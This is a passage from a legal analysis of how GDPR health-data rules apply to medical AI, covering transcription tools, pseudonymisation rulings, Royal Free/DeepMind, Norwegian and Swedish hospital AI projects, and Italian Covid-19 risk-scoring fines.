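| An engineer opens it to fix a fault the doctor reported | The doctor | Yes, if the engineer needs it and Article 9(3) is satisfied |
| The supplier's staff listen to samples to improve the product | The supplier | No |
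| The supplier trains its next model on it | The supplier | No |
| The supplier sells statistics drawn from the notes | The supplier | No |

Contracts in this market usually start from the position in the first two rows. In the data protection agreement of Doctolib (2026), a company that sells booking and messaging services to doctors, the subscriber is the controller and Doctolib the processor. Under Article 28(10), a supplier that decides to use the recordings for its own purposes counts as a controller for that use.

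The Spanish supervisory authority, the AEPD, has published general guidance on AI transcription that also suits medicine. According to Inside Privacy's *Spain’s Supervisory Authority Issues New Guidance on AI‑Based Voice Transcription*, controllers should choose only suppliers that clearly disclose whether they train models on voice data, whether people review the recordings, and where and for how long they keep them. The AEPD's *AI Voice Transcription (II)* warns of systematic errors and linguistic biases, and asks controllers to keep checking the software after they buy it. It also points out that a transcript is a representation attributed to a particular person and not a neutral text. If the software drops the "no" from "no chest pain", the record wrongly states that the patient has chest pain, and the next doctor may act on it.

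Doctors in Germany also need permission to record a consultation, because section 201 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to record another person's private words without authority. The doctor should therefore ask the patient, and any relative in the room, before starting the recording. This permission is separate from explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a). The doctor still relies on the care exception for the health data, and a patient who refuses to be recorded gets the same treatment and a typed note. Section 201 might not cover a tool that turned speech into text without storing any sound, but asking anyway takes little effort.

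### Cegedim Santé: when the supplier has a purpose of its own

Cegedim Santé, a software supplier, used patient records for its own purposes. French doctors use its software to manage their diaries, patient files and prescriptions. The company also invited some of these doctors to join an "observatory", as Taylor Wessing's *CNIL fines health data management software* describes. When doctors joined, their software sent data from their patient files to Cegedim Santé for use in studies. In return, they received a discount on their licence, according to the CNIL's *Délibération SAN-2024-013 du 5 septembre 2024* (2024).

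Other companies in the Cegedim group were also involved. *France's High Court Clarifies the Boundary Between Pseudonymization and Anonymization* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that by March 2021 the database held 13.4 million consultations linked to 4 million patient codes. A second database, with data from pharmacies, held about 78 million client identifiers.

Cegedim maintained that these data were anonymous, since they contained no names. The CNIL disagreed because each patient kept the same code from one visit to the next, so the database held histories, with more than three consultations per code on average. A history can identify someone even without a name. Suppose a record shows a man born in 1951 with a rare blood disease, a particular drug and three weeks of sick leave in March. Anyone who knew him could probably recognise him and learn everything else in his history. The codes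 made the data pseudonymised, so the GDPR applied in full.

The CNIL fined the company €800,000 for two breaches, one of which was processing health data without the required authorisation. Under the French data protection act, anyone who processes health data must either follow a standard that the CNIL has approved or obtain its authorisation. The act exempts processing for diagnosis and care by health professionals and others bound by professional secrecy, an exemption that roughly corresponds to the care exception. It covered the doctors' files on their patients, but Cegedim Santé needed authorisation to fill a database for studies.

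The other breach was of Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR, which requires lawful processing. The French health insurer runs an online service called HRi, which shows a doctor what it has reimbursed for a patient over the past twelve months. According to the EDPB's case summary, *Commercial prospecting*, whenever a doctor in the observatory viewed this history, the software automatically downloaded it into the patient's file and the company collected it. French social security law reserves access to these data for physicians, so the company's collection was unlawful even though the doctor was allowed to view them. An AI assistant could easily repeat this breach if it copied everything on the doctor's screen to its supplier by default.

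In its *Précisions concernant la décision de sanction de la CNIL* (2024), Cegedim Santé objected that the decision concerned only one product, Crossway, and 2,000 doctors who had signed a special contract to take part in public-interest research, and that it contradicted the outcome of two earlier CNIL inspections. The doctors' signatures do not help the company much, because the data concerned their patients, and a doctor's contract cannot replace the patients' explicit consent or an authorisation. The complaint about the earlier inspections is fairer, though it bears more on the size of the fine than on whether the data were anonymous.

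HSF Kramer's *French Supreme Court rules on pseudonymisation vs anonymisation* reported that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected the appeal on 13 February 2026, along with appeals by two other companies in the group, which the CNIL had fined €800,000 and €200,000. According to the copy of Ravia and Hammer's article on law.co.il, the court noted that rare treatments make patients easier to recognise and that the records could be combined with the companies' other data or with location data from third parties. The court also found the fines proportionate.

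Suppliers can run such databases lawfully with an authorisation, but they must meet its conditions. On 26 May 2026 the CNIL fined IQVIA Operations France, which does studies for drug companies, €5 million, more than six times the Cegedim Santé fine. According to the CNIL's *Health data* (2026), IQVIA had authorisations for two health data warehouses, one supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies, but had not respected the safeguards meant to limit the risks to patients.

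### Pseudonymised data after EDPS v SRB

While Cegedim's appeal was pending, the Court of Justice ruled on whether data that are personal for the organisation sharing them are also personal for a recipient that gets them without names. The same question arises when a hospital sends records without names to a supplier. *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), decided on 4 September 2025, arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, according to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, and it invited their comments. It passed some of these to the consultancy Deloitte, with a code in place of each commenter's name. Only the SRB could link the codes to the names.

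The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told people who submitted comments that Deloitte would receive them. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice later set the annulment aside. The case fell under Regulation 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU bodies, but that law defines personal data the same way as the GDPR.

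The Court rejected the view that pseudonymised data are always personal data for everyone. Whether they are depends on the circumstances, particularly whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*. But the Court assessed the duty to inform people about recipients from the controller's perspective at the time of collection, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). The SRB held the names, so the comments were personal data for it, and it had to name Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

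Suppose a hospital sends chest scans to an AI supplier under random codes and keeps the key. The scans remain health data for the hospital, so it still needs an Article 9 exception to send them and must tell patients who will receive them. The scans may fall outside the GDPR for the supplier, provided that it has no reasonable way to find out whose they are. The supplier has to check this carefully, because image files often carry dates and device numbers, a head scan can reveal a face, and the supplier may hold other data about the same hospital's patients.

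If the supplier is found unable to identify anyone, the case for demanding secrecy from its engineers is weaker, since they would see scans but learn no patient's secret. The judgment did not settle whether the hospital must still sign an Article 28 contract in that situation. The hospital would be unwise to skip it, because it remains responsible for the data and can use the contract to forbid the supplier from trying to identify patients.

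The judgment is less useful to suppliers that collect data straight from the medical record. Removing the names is itself processing of personal data, so a supplier that does this for its own purposes needs an Article 9 exception before the data can become anonymous in its hands. The data can also become personal again if the supplier passes it on, because the Court considered pseudonymised data personal where a later recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned.

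Cegedim's appeal tested the new approach on medical data five months later. According to Inside Privacy's *France's Highest Administrative Court Upholds CNIL's Standard on Anonymization*, the Conseil d'État would have accepted the data as anonymous only if the risk of the companies themselves re-identifying patients was insignificant. It was not, because the companies held millions of linked histories. A transcription supplier would find the test even harder to meet, because patients name themselves, their employers and their children, and a recording also contains the patient's voice.

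## Training on patient records: Royal Free and DeepMind, and hospital projects in Norway and Sweden

A supplier that trains its next model on a doctor's recordings does so for its own purposes, so it cannot use the care exception. A hospital that builds a tool from its own records has a better claim to the exception, because it already holds the data, its staff owe professional secrecy, and the tool will serve its own patients. But it still has to show that building a tool counts as "medical diagnosis" or "the provision of health care". The UK regulator thought that testing a tool did not count. The Swedish regulator was willing to treat training one as part of running a hospital. Norway has largely avoided the question by giving hospitals a separate permission.

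### The Royal Free's kidney alert

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors can often treat if they notice it early. The Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in London, wanted an app to warn its doctors. DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014, built one called Streams. Streams used a fixed NHS formula rather than machine learning. It compared a patient's latest blood test with earlier ones and alerted a clinician's phone if the level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, had risen too far.

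On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free trust signed an agreement with Google UK, an affiliate of DeepMind. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the agreement covered about 1.6 million partial records of identifiable people, including everyone who had come for treatment in the previous five years. HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) explained that the trust supplied the records for clinical safety tests. These tests check that software will not endanger patients before staff rely on it.

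The trust defended the data sharing as "direct care". Doctors in England may share confidential information within the team treating a patient without asking each time, because the law treats someone who seeks treatment as agreeing to this. The trust argued that this implied consent also covered Streams, because the app existed to treat patients. It said it could not pick out the relevant patients in advance, because any patient might develop a kidney injury and the formula needs earlier results for comparison.

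The National Data Guardian, who advises the English health service on confidentiality, told the trust in early 2017 that it had sent the records to DeepMind to test an app, not to treat anyone. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's supervisory authority, agreed in its decision of 3 July 2017. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) found that patients would not have expected this use of their records and that the trust had not adequately told them about it, so those who did not know could not object. The ICO was also not persuaded that the tests needed all 1.6 million records, and it found that the original contract did not bind DeepMind tightly enough.

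The ICO objected to how the trust had tested the app but accepted that doctors could use it on patients. It imposed no fine, because the law then reserved fines for failures likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and the trust's formal undertaking allowed Streams to go on using the data, as A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* noted. The trust still had to establish a proper legal basis for future processing, according to the ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019).

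The ICO applied the UK's 1998 statute, ten months before the GDPR took effect, and its decision binds no regulator in the EU. The reasoning still matters because Article 9(2)(h) also depends on the purpose of the processing and whether it is necessary. The trust lost even though the 1998 statute counted medical research among "medical purposes", and it would probably have had a weaker case under the GDPR because point (h) does not mention research.

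Still, the trust had a good reason to use real records, because a medical app has to be tested before doctors depend on it, and invented records may not expose the same faults. The ICO did not rule out such tests. It objected to the scale, the failure to tell patients and the contract, so it might have accepted a test on a few thousand records, with notices in the clinics and a proper agreement. Training an AI model is harder to justify than testing a finished formula, because it usually needs many more records.

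### Heart failure from electrocardiograms

Akershus University Hospital (Ahus), just outside Oslo, has been developing a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. An ECG is quicker and cheaper than the ultrasound scan doctors usually need to confirm heart failure. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area.

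A model like this needs thousands of old ECGs and, for each one, a record of whether the patient had heart failure. *Enabling Clinical Trials of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ranjbar, Ravn and colleagues, describes how Ahus set this up. The team linked ECGs from the hospital's archive, including those sent in by ambulances, with medical records and national registers. They worked on a copy of the archive so that experiments could not disturb the clinical systems. One layer of their platform handles the sensitive data. A second layer receives the data without identifiers and can send them to outside computers for training, for which Ahus used Google's cloud.

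Ranjbar and colleagues call the data in the second layer anonymised in one passage but say in another that the cloud could reach only pseudonymised data. The legal difference is large. The hospital keeps an index of each dataset in the first layer, so "pseudonymised" is the safer description, and the GDPR applies to what the hospital does with the data. Sykehuset i Vestfold (2025), another Norwegian hospital, tells its staff that the GDPR applies to developing AI in any type of project.

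The hospital's plan has several stages, and they don't all have the same legal ground. The table groups them by whether the output can help the patient whose ECG is used.

| Stage | Whose ECGs | Does a treating doctor see the result? | Most plausible Article 9 ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the archive | Past patients | No | Research |
| Running silently on new ECGs to check accuracy | Current patients | No | Research |
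| Clinical trial | Current patients | Yes | Care for the diagnosis, research or consent for the study |
| Routine use | Current patients | Yes | Care |
| Retraining when accuracy drops | Recent patients | No | Research, or quality improvement if national law allows it |

During silent running, nobody acts on the model's results, so patients get the same care they would get without it. This is the easiest stage to mistake for diagnosis, because the model analyses the hearts of patients who are in the hospital at the time. Silent running resembles the Royal Free's tests.

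Norway's supervisory authority, Datatilsynet, took the Ahus project into its sandbox, a programme in which it advises on projects still under development. According to Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects*, the regulator, the hospital and Norway's equality ombud focused on whether the algorithm might discriminate, for example by diagnosing some types of patient better than others.

The legal ground for developing a model therefore has to come from Norwegian health law. Ranjbar and colleagues explain that a hospital must normally get consent, either by asking the patients already in its registers or by collecting new data from patients who agree. But section 29 of the Health Personnel Act now allows an exemption if obtaining consent or new data is not feasible and an ethical review finds the use significantly beneficial and harmless. Section 29 can serve as the national law on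 which the GDPR's research exception depends, but it is not an extra exception to Article 9. A doctor who later uses the finished model on a patient does not need section 29, because the care exception covers that use and the hospital's duty to treat patients supplies the legal basis.

Norway also allows internal quality assurance, but more narrowly. Ahus' *Privacy and ethics* states that management may set up such projects under the Patient Journal Act and the Health Personnel Act, on a recommendation from the data protection officer. The projects are meant to structure information the hospital already has, for its own needs, and "not to create something new". A model that finds heart failure in an ECG is something new, so this route does not appear to cover its training.

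Datatilsynet made a similar distinction outside medicine. NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, wanted to predict which people on sick leave would need follow-up two months later. Datatilsynet concluded that NAV had a legal basis for using AI to support its decisions but doubted that the same basis covered developing the algorithm from people's data. Welfare law differs from health law, but the difficulty is the same because legislators wrote the agency's powers for deciding cases, not for building software.

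Ranjbar, Skolt and colleagues, in *Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the sandbox judged the risk of bias in the ECG model to be low, though it suggested monitoring the model and training the clinicians who use it. They add that information about characteristics such as ethnicity is generally not available and that collecting it may conflict with other rules. Ethnic origin is a special category of data, so a hospital that wants to check whether its model works equally well for every ethnic group must find an Article 9 ground for recording ethnicity. The list of exceptions does not include checking for discrimination.

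Sandbox reports deserve some caution as legal authority. Datatilsynet tells participants that its conclusions are not binding decisions or prior approval. The reports show how a regulator reasons when it is trying to help, and a court could reason differently. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) describes the programme as a regulatory experiment that started in 2020 and takes about four projects a year.

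### Two Swedish hospitals, one model

Sweden's supervisory authority, IMY, examined the legal basis in more detail in its first sandbox pilot, in autumn 2022. Region Halland, which runs health care on the west coast, and Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. A hospital may have too few such patients to train a good model alone, but patient records are confidential and the two organisations did not want to pool them.

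They turned to federated learning, a method for training a shared model while each hospital keeps its records. According to IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), the final report on the pilot, it works like this:

1. The hospitals agree on the model's design and on the variables it will use, such as sex, age and length of stay.
2. Each hospital trains its own copy on its own patients. For every past stay, the model produces a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the patient will return within 30 days. The training software compares this with what happened and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each variable counts.
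3. After an agreed number of passes through the data, each hospital sends its weights to a central server. The records stay where they are.
4. The server combines the two sets of weights into one shared model and sends it back to both hospitals.
5. Each hospital continues training from the shared weights, and the cycle repeats as many times as they have agreed.

In the most common version of the method, the server averages the hospitals' model weights, giving more influence to the hospital with more patients. Suppose one hospital calculates a weight of 0.30 for some variable from 2,000 stays, and the other calculates 0.42 from 4,000. The shared weight is (2,000 × 0.30 + 4,000 × 0.42) / 6,000 = 0.38, and neither hospital has seen the other's records.

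The hospitals used no real patient data during the pilot. IMY was advising on whether they could.

### May each hospital train on its own patients?

According to IMY's *English Summary*, there "appears to be" a legal basis. IMY chose the public-interest task in Article 6(1)(e) as that basis and the care exception to lift the Article 9 prohibition. Both depend on national law, so the main question was whether Swedish health law covered building an AI tool.

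The Swedish Patient Data Act lists the purposes for which health care providers may process patient data. One of them is to systematically and continuously develop and secure the quality of their work, which another statute requires every provider to do. The explanatory documents behind that duty date from the mid-1990s. They do not mention anything like AI and describe quality work mainly as keeping track of incidents and deviations. IMY considered that this description reflected how hospitals worked at the time. It adopted what its summary calls a "dynamic and technology-neutral interpretation", under which the meaning of quality work can change with technology. Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare also favoured a fairly free reading, provided that the tool could be expected to lead to better and safer care.

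The project was a good candidate for this reading. The 1990s documents listed readmissions, which the model was meant to predict, among the deviations that hospitals were to track. Hospitals were counting readmissions long before they could forecast them, and forecasting can easily be seen as part of the same work. A model that diagnosed a rare disease for the first time would be further from what the drafters had in mind.

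IMY also found the training necessary, since the hospitals could not produce a working tool without it. The training met the professional secrecy requirement in Article 9(3) at this stage, because Swedish law binds health care staff to secrecy.

The weakest step is foreseeability, which recital 41 requires of the law. A heart patient who read that hospitals "develop quality" would hardly think of machine learning. IMY accepted that the data were sensitive but thought that the safeguards in the Patient Data Act and the strong public interest could make up for the general wording. It left aside whether the hospitals would use more data than they needed and how they would inform their patients. Both were among the points on which the Royal Free failed, so IMY's answer on the legal ground did not establish that the Swedish project was lawful.

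### Can a model's weights disclose a patient?

The hospitals had chosen federated learning so that neither would receive the other's patient data, but IMY concluded that they might receive some anyway. The software calculates the model's weights from patient records, and a model that trains too long on a small group can fit individual patients instead of general patterns. Someone with the right skills may then be able to recover patient data from the weights, and IMY examined two ways of doing so.

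In a membership inference attack, one hospital tries to find out whether a particular record was in the other's training data. It runs the shared model on records of its own patients, which were in the training data, and on invented records, which were not, and trains a second model to tell the two groups apart from the shared model's outputs. It then tests plausible records, such as one for a 67-year-old woman with blood group AB. If the second model classifies that record as training data and the hospital has no such patient, she was probably treated at the other hospital. Because all the patients in the data have heart failure, a match also reveals her diagnosis.

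A model inversion attack starts with a random record and changes its values step by step until the model's output approaches 1. According to IMY, a record that scores this high was probably in the training data. That inference is unreliable unless the model has been badly overtrained, because a good model should also give high scores to very ill patients who were not in the training data.

The hospitals estimated that either attack would take specialist knowledge, bad intent and a couple of weeks' work. IMY still found that it could not rule out disclosure, so it treated the exchange of weights in this project as a disclosure of patient data that needed its own legal support. It stressed that it might reach a different conclusion about other forms of federated learning.

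That is a demanding standard, and a court might not apply it today. Under Recital 26, the test is which means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, given the cost and time involved, and two public hospitals have little reason to spend weeks trying to identify each other's patients. The Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* also makes the recipient's realistic ability to identify people decisive. A record of "woman, 68, three days in hospital" does not identify anyone by itself, but a neighbouring hospital that has treated the same woman may be able to identify her.

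The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 is closer to IMY's caution. The EDPB rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the training data from it or obtain them through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators should decide case by case and expect the developer to have documents proving that the model is anonymous. The EDPB lists membership inference and model inversion among the attacks developers should test against.

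Under the opinion, hospitals can attack their own model before they share it and record what they find. To lower the risk, IMY suggests using a simpler model, stopping the training earlier, or adding differential privacy, which mixes random noise into the calculations so that one patient's record cannot noticeably change the result. But noise also makes a model less accurate, especially when it has few patients to train on, and a shortage of patients is a common reason for using federated learning.

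### Secrecy between two hospitals

If the weights contain patient data, each hospital needs permission to disclose them to the other. IMY thought the public-interest task and the care exception could in principle apply here too. But Sweden's Patient Data Act allows a provider to use patient data to improve the quality of its own work, and IMY was unsure whether this covered disclosing data to someone else, even if the provider got a better model in return.

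The Act does allow disclosures that other legislation provides for, and Swedish public authorities must give each other information on request. But that duty does not cover information protected by secrecy, which generally includes patient data. IMY did not examine whether any exceptions to secrecy could apply, or whether one hospital would have a legal basis for processing data from the other.

Each hospital can probably train a model alone, but it is far from clear that they can lawfully train one together, even though the shared model would be better and no records would leave either hospital. The main obstacle is a national rule that protects patients against disclosure to another hospital almost as firmly as against disclosure to a stranger. Article 9 is less of an obstacle because staff at both hospitals owe professional secrecy. Only parliament can change the national rule, though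 a regulator can interpret it generously.

### Is quality improvement a form of care?

IMY's reading of the care exception has support in the GDPR. Point (h) covers the management of health care services, and recital 53 mentions quality control as part of that management. Hospitals have long studied their own results to improve treatment for later patients. If a ward may count its readmissions and change its discharge routine, it seems arbitrary to forbid a more accurate method for the same purpose. The data also stay inside the hospital, among people bound by secrecy, which the research route does not guarantee.

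The main objection is that this reading has no obvious limit. Every medical AI tool aims at better care, so a hospital could describe any training project as quality improvement and would then rarely need the research exception or its safeguards. The Court of Justice said in the ZQ judgment that courts must read the exceptions restrictively. The quality-improvement label also gives little guidance on what is allowed. Sweden and Norway both allow quality work on patient records, but Sweden's IMY accepted a new prediction tool as an example of it, while Norway's Ahus tells its staff that such projects may not create anything new.

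The objection is persuasive for new tools but less so for existing ones. A hospital that checks whether a tool it already uses is accurate for its own patients, and adjusts the alert threshold if it is not, is managing its own service, so the care exception should cover that. Training a new model goes further. A Swedish hospital can cite a statutory duty and its regulator's report in support, but a hospital in a country without a comparable statute would be taking a considerable risk. The reasoning does not extend in any country to a hospital that sells the model or trains it for a company, because it is then no longer improving the quality of its own care.

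### The research exception

Training a model looks much like research. The developers state what they want to predict, set aside some patients for testing, measure the errors and, if they are conscientious, publish them. Article 9(2)(j) suits this work and does not require consent, so a hospital can include patients who have moved away or died. Article 89(1) requires safeguards, above all data minimisation, which means using no more data than the purpose requires. Developers must use anonymous data if the research can succeed with them, and otherwise must pseudonymise the data if the research can still succeed.

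Ranjbar and colleagues argue that such rules suit traditional medical research better than machine learning, which relies on extensive data. That is true of a rule that makes researchers name every variable in advance, but minimisation does not set a maximum number of records. A developer can justify a large dataset by training the model on a tenth of the data, then a fifth, and so on, and showing that accuracy is still rising when the last records are added. If accuracy levelled off long before that, the remaining records were unnecessary. The Royal Free could not offer comparable evidence to justify 1.6 million records.

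A harder objection is that companies developing ordinary commercial products may want to call their work research for the legal advantages. Reuse for research counts as compatible with the original purpose. Under Article 14, a developer that received the records from someone else need not inform each patient if this would take disproportionate effort, and under Article 17 it can refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research. Recital 159 describes research broadly enough to suit such companies, but a recital cannot replace the national law that point (j) requires. Cegedim Santé was fined even though it called its database public-interest research. Developers should now also check their projects against the EDPB's 2026 guidelines on scientific research.

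Where national law has implemented the research exception, it is the most natural ground for a hospital that trains a model under an ethics committee's supervision and publishes the results. The exception does not last for the whole life of the tool. If the model keeps collecting data for its next version once doctors use it in routine care, the hospital needs a genuine research project that is still running.

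### Germany's Health Data Use Act

National legislators can spare hospitals much of this argument by stating what hospitals may do. Germany did so in the Health Data Use Act (*Gesundheitsdatennutzungsgesetz*), in force since March 2024. Section 6 allows health care institutions to reuse data they lawfully store under the care exception, without patients' consent, for quality assurance, medical research and statistics. They must pseudonymise the data, anonymise them as soon as the purpose allows, and inform the public about this use.

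The Act settles the question that IMY had to answer by interpretation. A German hospital that trains a readmission model on its own patients' records does not have to decide whether it is doing quality work or research, because the Act permits both. Because parliament debated the rule and patients can read it, it is much easier to defend as foreseeable than a phrase about quality from the 1990s.

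Under section 6, institutions may not pass the data to third parties unless the patient consents or another law allows it. The permission therefore does little for a company that wants to train a product on records from twenty hospitals. A small hospital may train on its own records, but these may be too few to be useful. Publicly funded groups of institutions may use data jointly if, among other conditions, the supervisory authority agrees. Two German hospitals in the position of Halland and Sahlgrenska would therefore at least know which authority to ask for approval.

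Patients complain instead that the Act replaces their consent with a public notice. Someone with a psychiatric history or HIV may reasonably think that a notice on a hospital website is a weak safeguard. Patients may still have a right to object, but they can use it only if they know about the reuse. The best reply is that the data stay with an institution that already holds them, and its staff can be prosecuted for disclosing them. That reply becomes weaker each time legislators allow more recipients.

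A national statute also applies only within its own country. A developer who wants German and Swedish records needs a legal ground under each country's law until the European Health Data Space opens a common route to such data or the EU adopts the AI exception now under negotiation.

### Asking the patients

Explicit consent avoids most of these difficulties. Unless national law rules it out, both hospitals and companies can rely on it, whether training counts as care, research or something in between. It is also the only one of these grounds that lets patients decide. If the Royal Free had asked for consent, patients would at least have known that a Google company would receive their records.

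Getting consent from the large numbers of past patients in a training set is seldom practical. Asking new patients at admission is easier, but people who have just arrived with chest pain are poorly placed to decide whether their records should be used for machine learning, and they may suspect that refusing will affect their treatment. The hospital should ask at a calmer moment and keep the request separate from the consent form for treatment.

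Relying on consent can also make the model worse, because patients who agree tend to differ from those who do not, often in age, education, language or how ill they are. If older immigrants rarely sign the form, a heart-failure model will have few of them to train on and may miss the disease in them more often. The Norwegian sandbox was worried about this kind of bias. The hospital may be unable to detect it because it has no data on those who refused.

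Patients can withdraw consent at any time. Training already done remains lawful, but the hospital must leave the patient's record out of further training and delete its training copy unless it has another ground for keeping it. The hospital can continue to use the trained model if it is anonymous by the EDPB's standard. If an attacker could still recover the patient's data from the weights, deleting the record does not remove those data, and the hospital may have to retrain the model without that patient's record.

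## Scoring a whole population for risk: the Italian Covid-19 algorithms

The hospitals in Norway and Sweden wanted old records to build a tool, but three health authorities in north-eastern Italy already had one. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they ran an algorithm over the records of the people they served, including people who were not under treatment, to find those most at risk of complications if they caught the virus. They relied on the care exception, which lists "preventive medicine" among its purposes. Italy's supervisory authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante, or Garante Privacy), rejected that argument and fined each of them €55,000.

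### Who made the lists, and from what

Italian regions provide public health care through local health authorities, which run hospitals and organise services such as family medicine and prevention. The authorities in this case were Friuli Occidentale, Friuli Centrale and Giuliano Isontina, all in Friuli Venezia Giulia, a region of about 1.2 million people. The region had asked them to process the data and specified how, according to *Relazione 2022*, the annual report of the regulator, Garante Privacy. According to the law firm Portolano Cavallo (2023), the data came from databases that the authorities already held, and the Garante's inquiry began after a doctor reported the matter.

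Health services call this population stratification, which means sorting everyone they are responsible for into groups by expected need. A program typically links each resident's hospital stays, prescriptions and diagnoses, looks for conditions that raise the risk, and assigns a class. For example, a 72-year-old woman who uses insulin and spent a week in hospital with pneumonia four years ago would probably fall into a high-risk group, even if she feels well and has no appointment.

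The authorities wanted to know in advance which tests and treatments would suit such a person if she became infected. Van Quathem's *Italian Garante Fines Three Hospitals Over Their Use of AI*, a lawyer's note on the decisions, reports that the risk groups also determined patients' priority on waiting lists. If a score alone had determined a patient's place on a list, the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions might also have applied.

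### Why the Garante rejected the care exception

The authorities said that predictive medicine was part of their ordinary health care work. The Garante, as quoted by Van Quathem, replied that predicting whether a patient may develop an illness was "additional and autonomous" to the processing strictly necessary for standard care and prevention. On that view, point (h) did not apply, and the authorities needed each person's specific, informed consent, which they had not asked for.

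According to the annual report, a public body may also process health data under Article 2-sexies of the Italian data protection code, which implements the "substantial public interest" exception in point (g). A legal provision must specify the types of data, the permitted operations, the public interest at stake and the safeguards. The Garante found no such provision for the Covid-19 lists.

An Italian emergency decree of May 2020 allowed the Ministry of Health to use health service data to forecast the population's future needs, once a ministerial decree had set the details and the Garante had given its opinion. Local health authorities had no equivalent power.

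The region had requested the lists, but the Garante held that a health authority remains the controller of its patients' records when someone else requests the processing, and must check for itself whether the request has a legal basis. It had made the same point ten months earlier, in February 2022, when it reprimanded seven other regions and the province of Bolzano for running algorithms over the health data of their entire populations at the ministry's request. The eight belonged to a ministry working group on predicting health needs, which the Garante had attended as an observer before opening its inquiry. It did not fine them, mainly because they had worked with pseudonymised data and had sent the ministry only aggregated figures. The lists in Friuli Venezia Giulia, by contrast, classified individual patients so that doctors could treat them differently.

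The Garante found two further breaches, which would have been breaches even if the care exception had applied:

- **No notice.** Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a controller to tell people what it does with their data and why. The authorities had not told residents about the purpose or method of the scoring. The woman of 72 could not have pointed out that the pneumonia was a coding error, or objected to the scoring, because she did not know about it.
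- **No impact assessment.** Article 35 requires a controller to assess the risks in advance when processing is likely to endanger people's rights. Guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party list criteria for recognising such processing, and two are usually enough. The Garante found that two certainly applied, since the data were sensitive and the people were vulnerable, and that large scale and innovative technology could be added.

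The emergency did not excuse the authorities either, because the pandemic legislation had not suspended Article 35. The Garante added that national legislation could not have suspended it.

The Garante also ordered the three authorities to delete the data they had produced. The fines were modest. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of published penalties, ranks the one against Giuliano Isontina 61st of 270 in health care and lists the large number of people affected as an aggravating factor. The Garante's report and the legal commentary on the fines mention no appeal. But in a separate dispute over access to patient records, Italy's Court of Cassation held on 6 March 2025 that regional rules do not release a health authority from its duties as controller, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026). An authority that appealed on the ground that it had followed the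 region's instructions would now have to address that ruling.

### The case for the health authorities

The authorities' argument was stronger than the outcome suggests. "Preventive medicine" is the first purpose in point (h), and prevention requires looking at people who are not yet ill. A doctor who knows beforehand that the 72-year-old woman is at risk can arrange an early test instead of waiting to treat her when she arrives with a fever. If the exception covered only patients with a current complaint, the word "preventive" would add little.

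Stratification is also an established part of Italian health policy. The latest version of the national plan for chronic illness, the *Piano Nazionale della Cronicità* (2024), has the stratification and targeting of the population as its first phase. Although the plan postdates the lists, it is strong evidence that sorting residents by risk has some connection to standard care.

The authorities could have argued necessity too. Under the Court of Justice's test in the credit agency case, they would have had to show that no less intrusive method worked as well. Asking a million people for consent would have taken months in a fast-moving epidemic, and the frail and isolated people the lists were meant to find might have been the least likely to answer. Family doctors could have gone through their own files by hand, but slowly and with uneven results.

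The phrase "management of health care systems" offers a further argument. An authority that expects a wave of infections has to plan beds, home visits and drugs, and recital 53 lists monitoring and alerts among the reasons for processing health data in the interest of society. This argument is weaker because the ministry's regional partners could answer its planning questions with aggregated data. Authorities can also use stratification for purposes other than care. Garante Privacy's *Parere al Consiglio di Stato sulle nuove modalità di ripartizione* (2020) addresses a ministry plan to divide the national health fund among the regions on the basis of stratified populations. If "management" covered every use of a risk score, a resident's diagnoses could be used in budget negotiations as easily as in treatment.

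### What the text of point (h) requires

The best reply to the authorities is that, besides serving a listed purpose, processing under point (h) must rest on Union or national law or on a contract with a health professional. Residents without an appointment had made no such contract for the scoring, so the authorities needed a law.

The words "on the basis of Union or Member State law" more naturally apply to the whole list of purposes, including preventive medicine, than to management alone. The authorities could have argued otherwise from the Italian text, which *Mapping data protection* reproduces, because those words come directly after "management of health or social care systems and services", with no comma between them. But the same phrase offers a contract with a health professional as an alternative to a law, and such a contract makes little sense for managing a health system and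 a great deal of sense for diagnosis and treatment. The argument would not have helped the authorities anyway, because the ZQ judgment also requires a legal basis in Article 6(1), and the natural one for a public body, a task in the public interest, must be laid down by law under Article 6(3).

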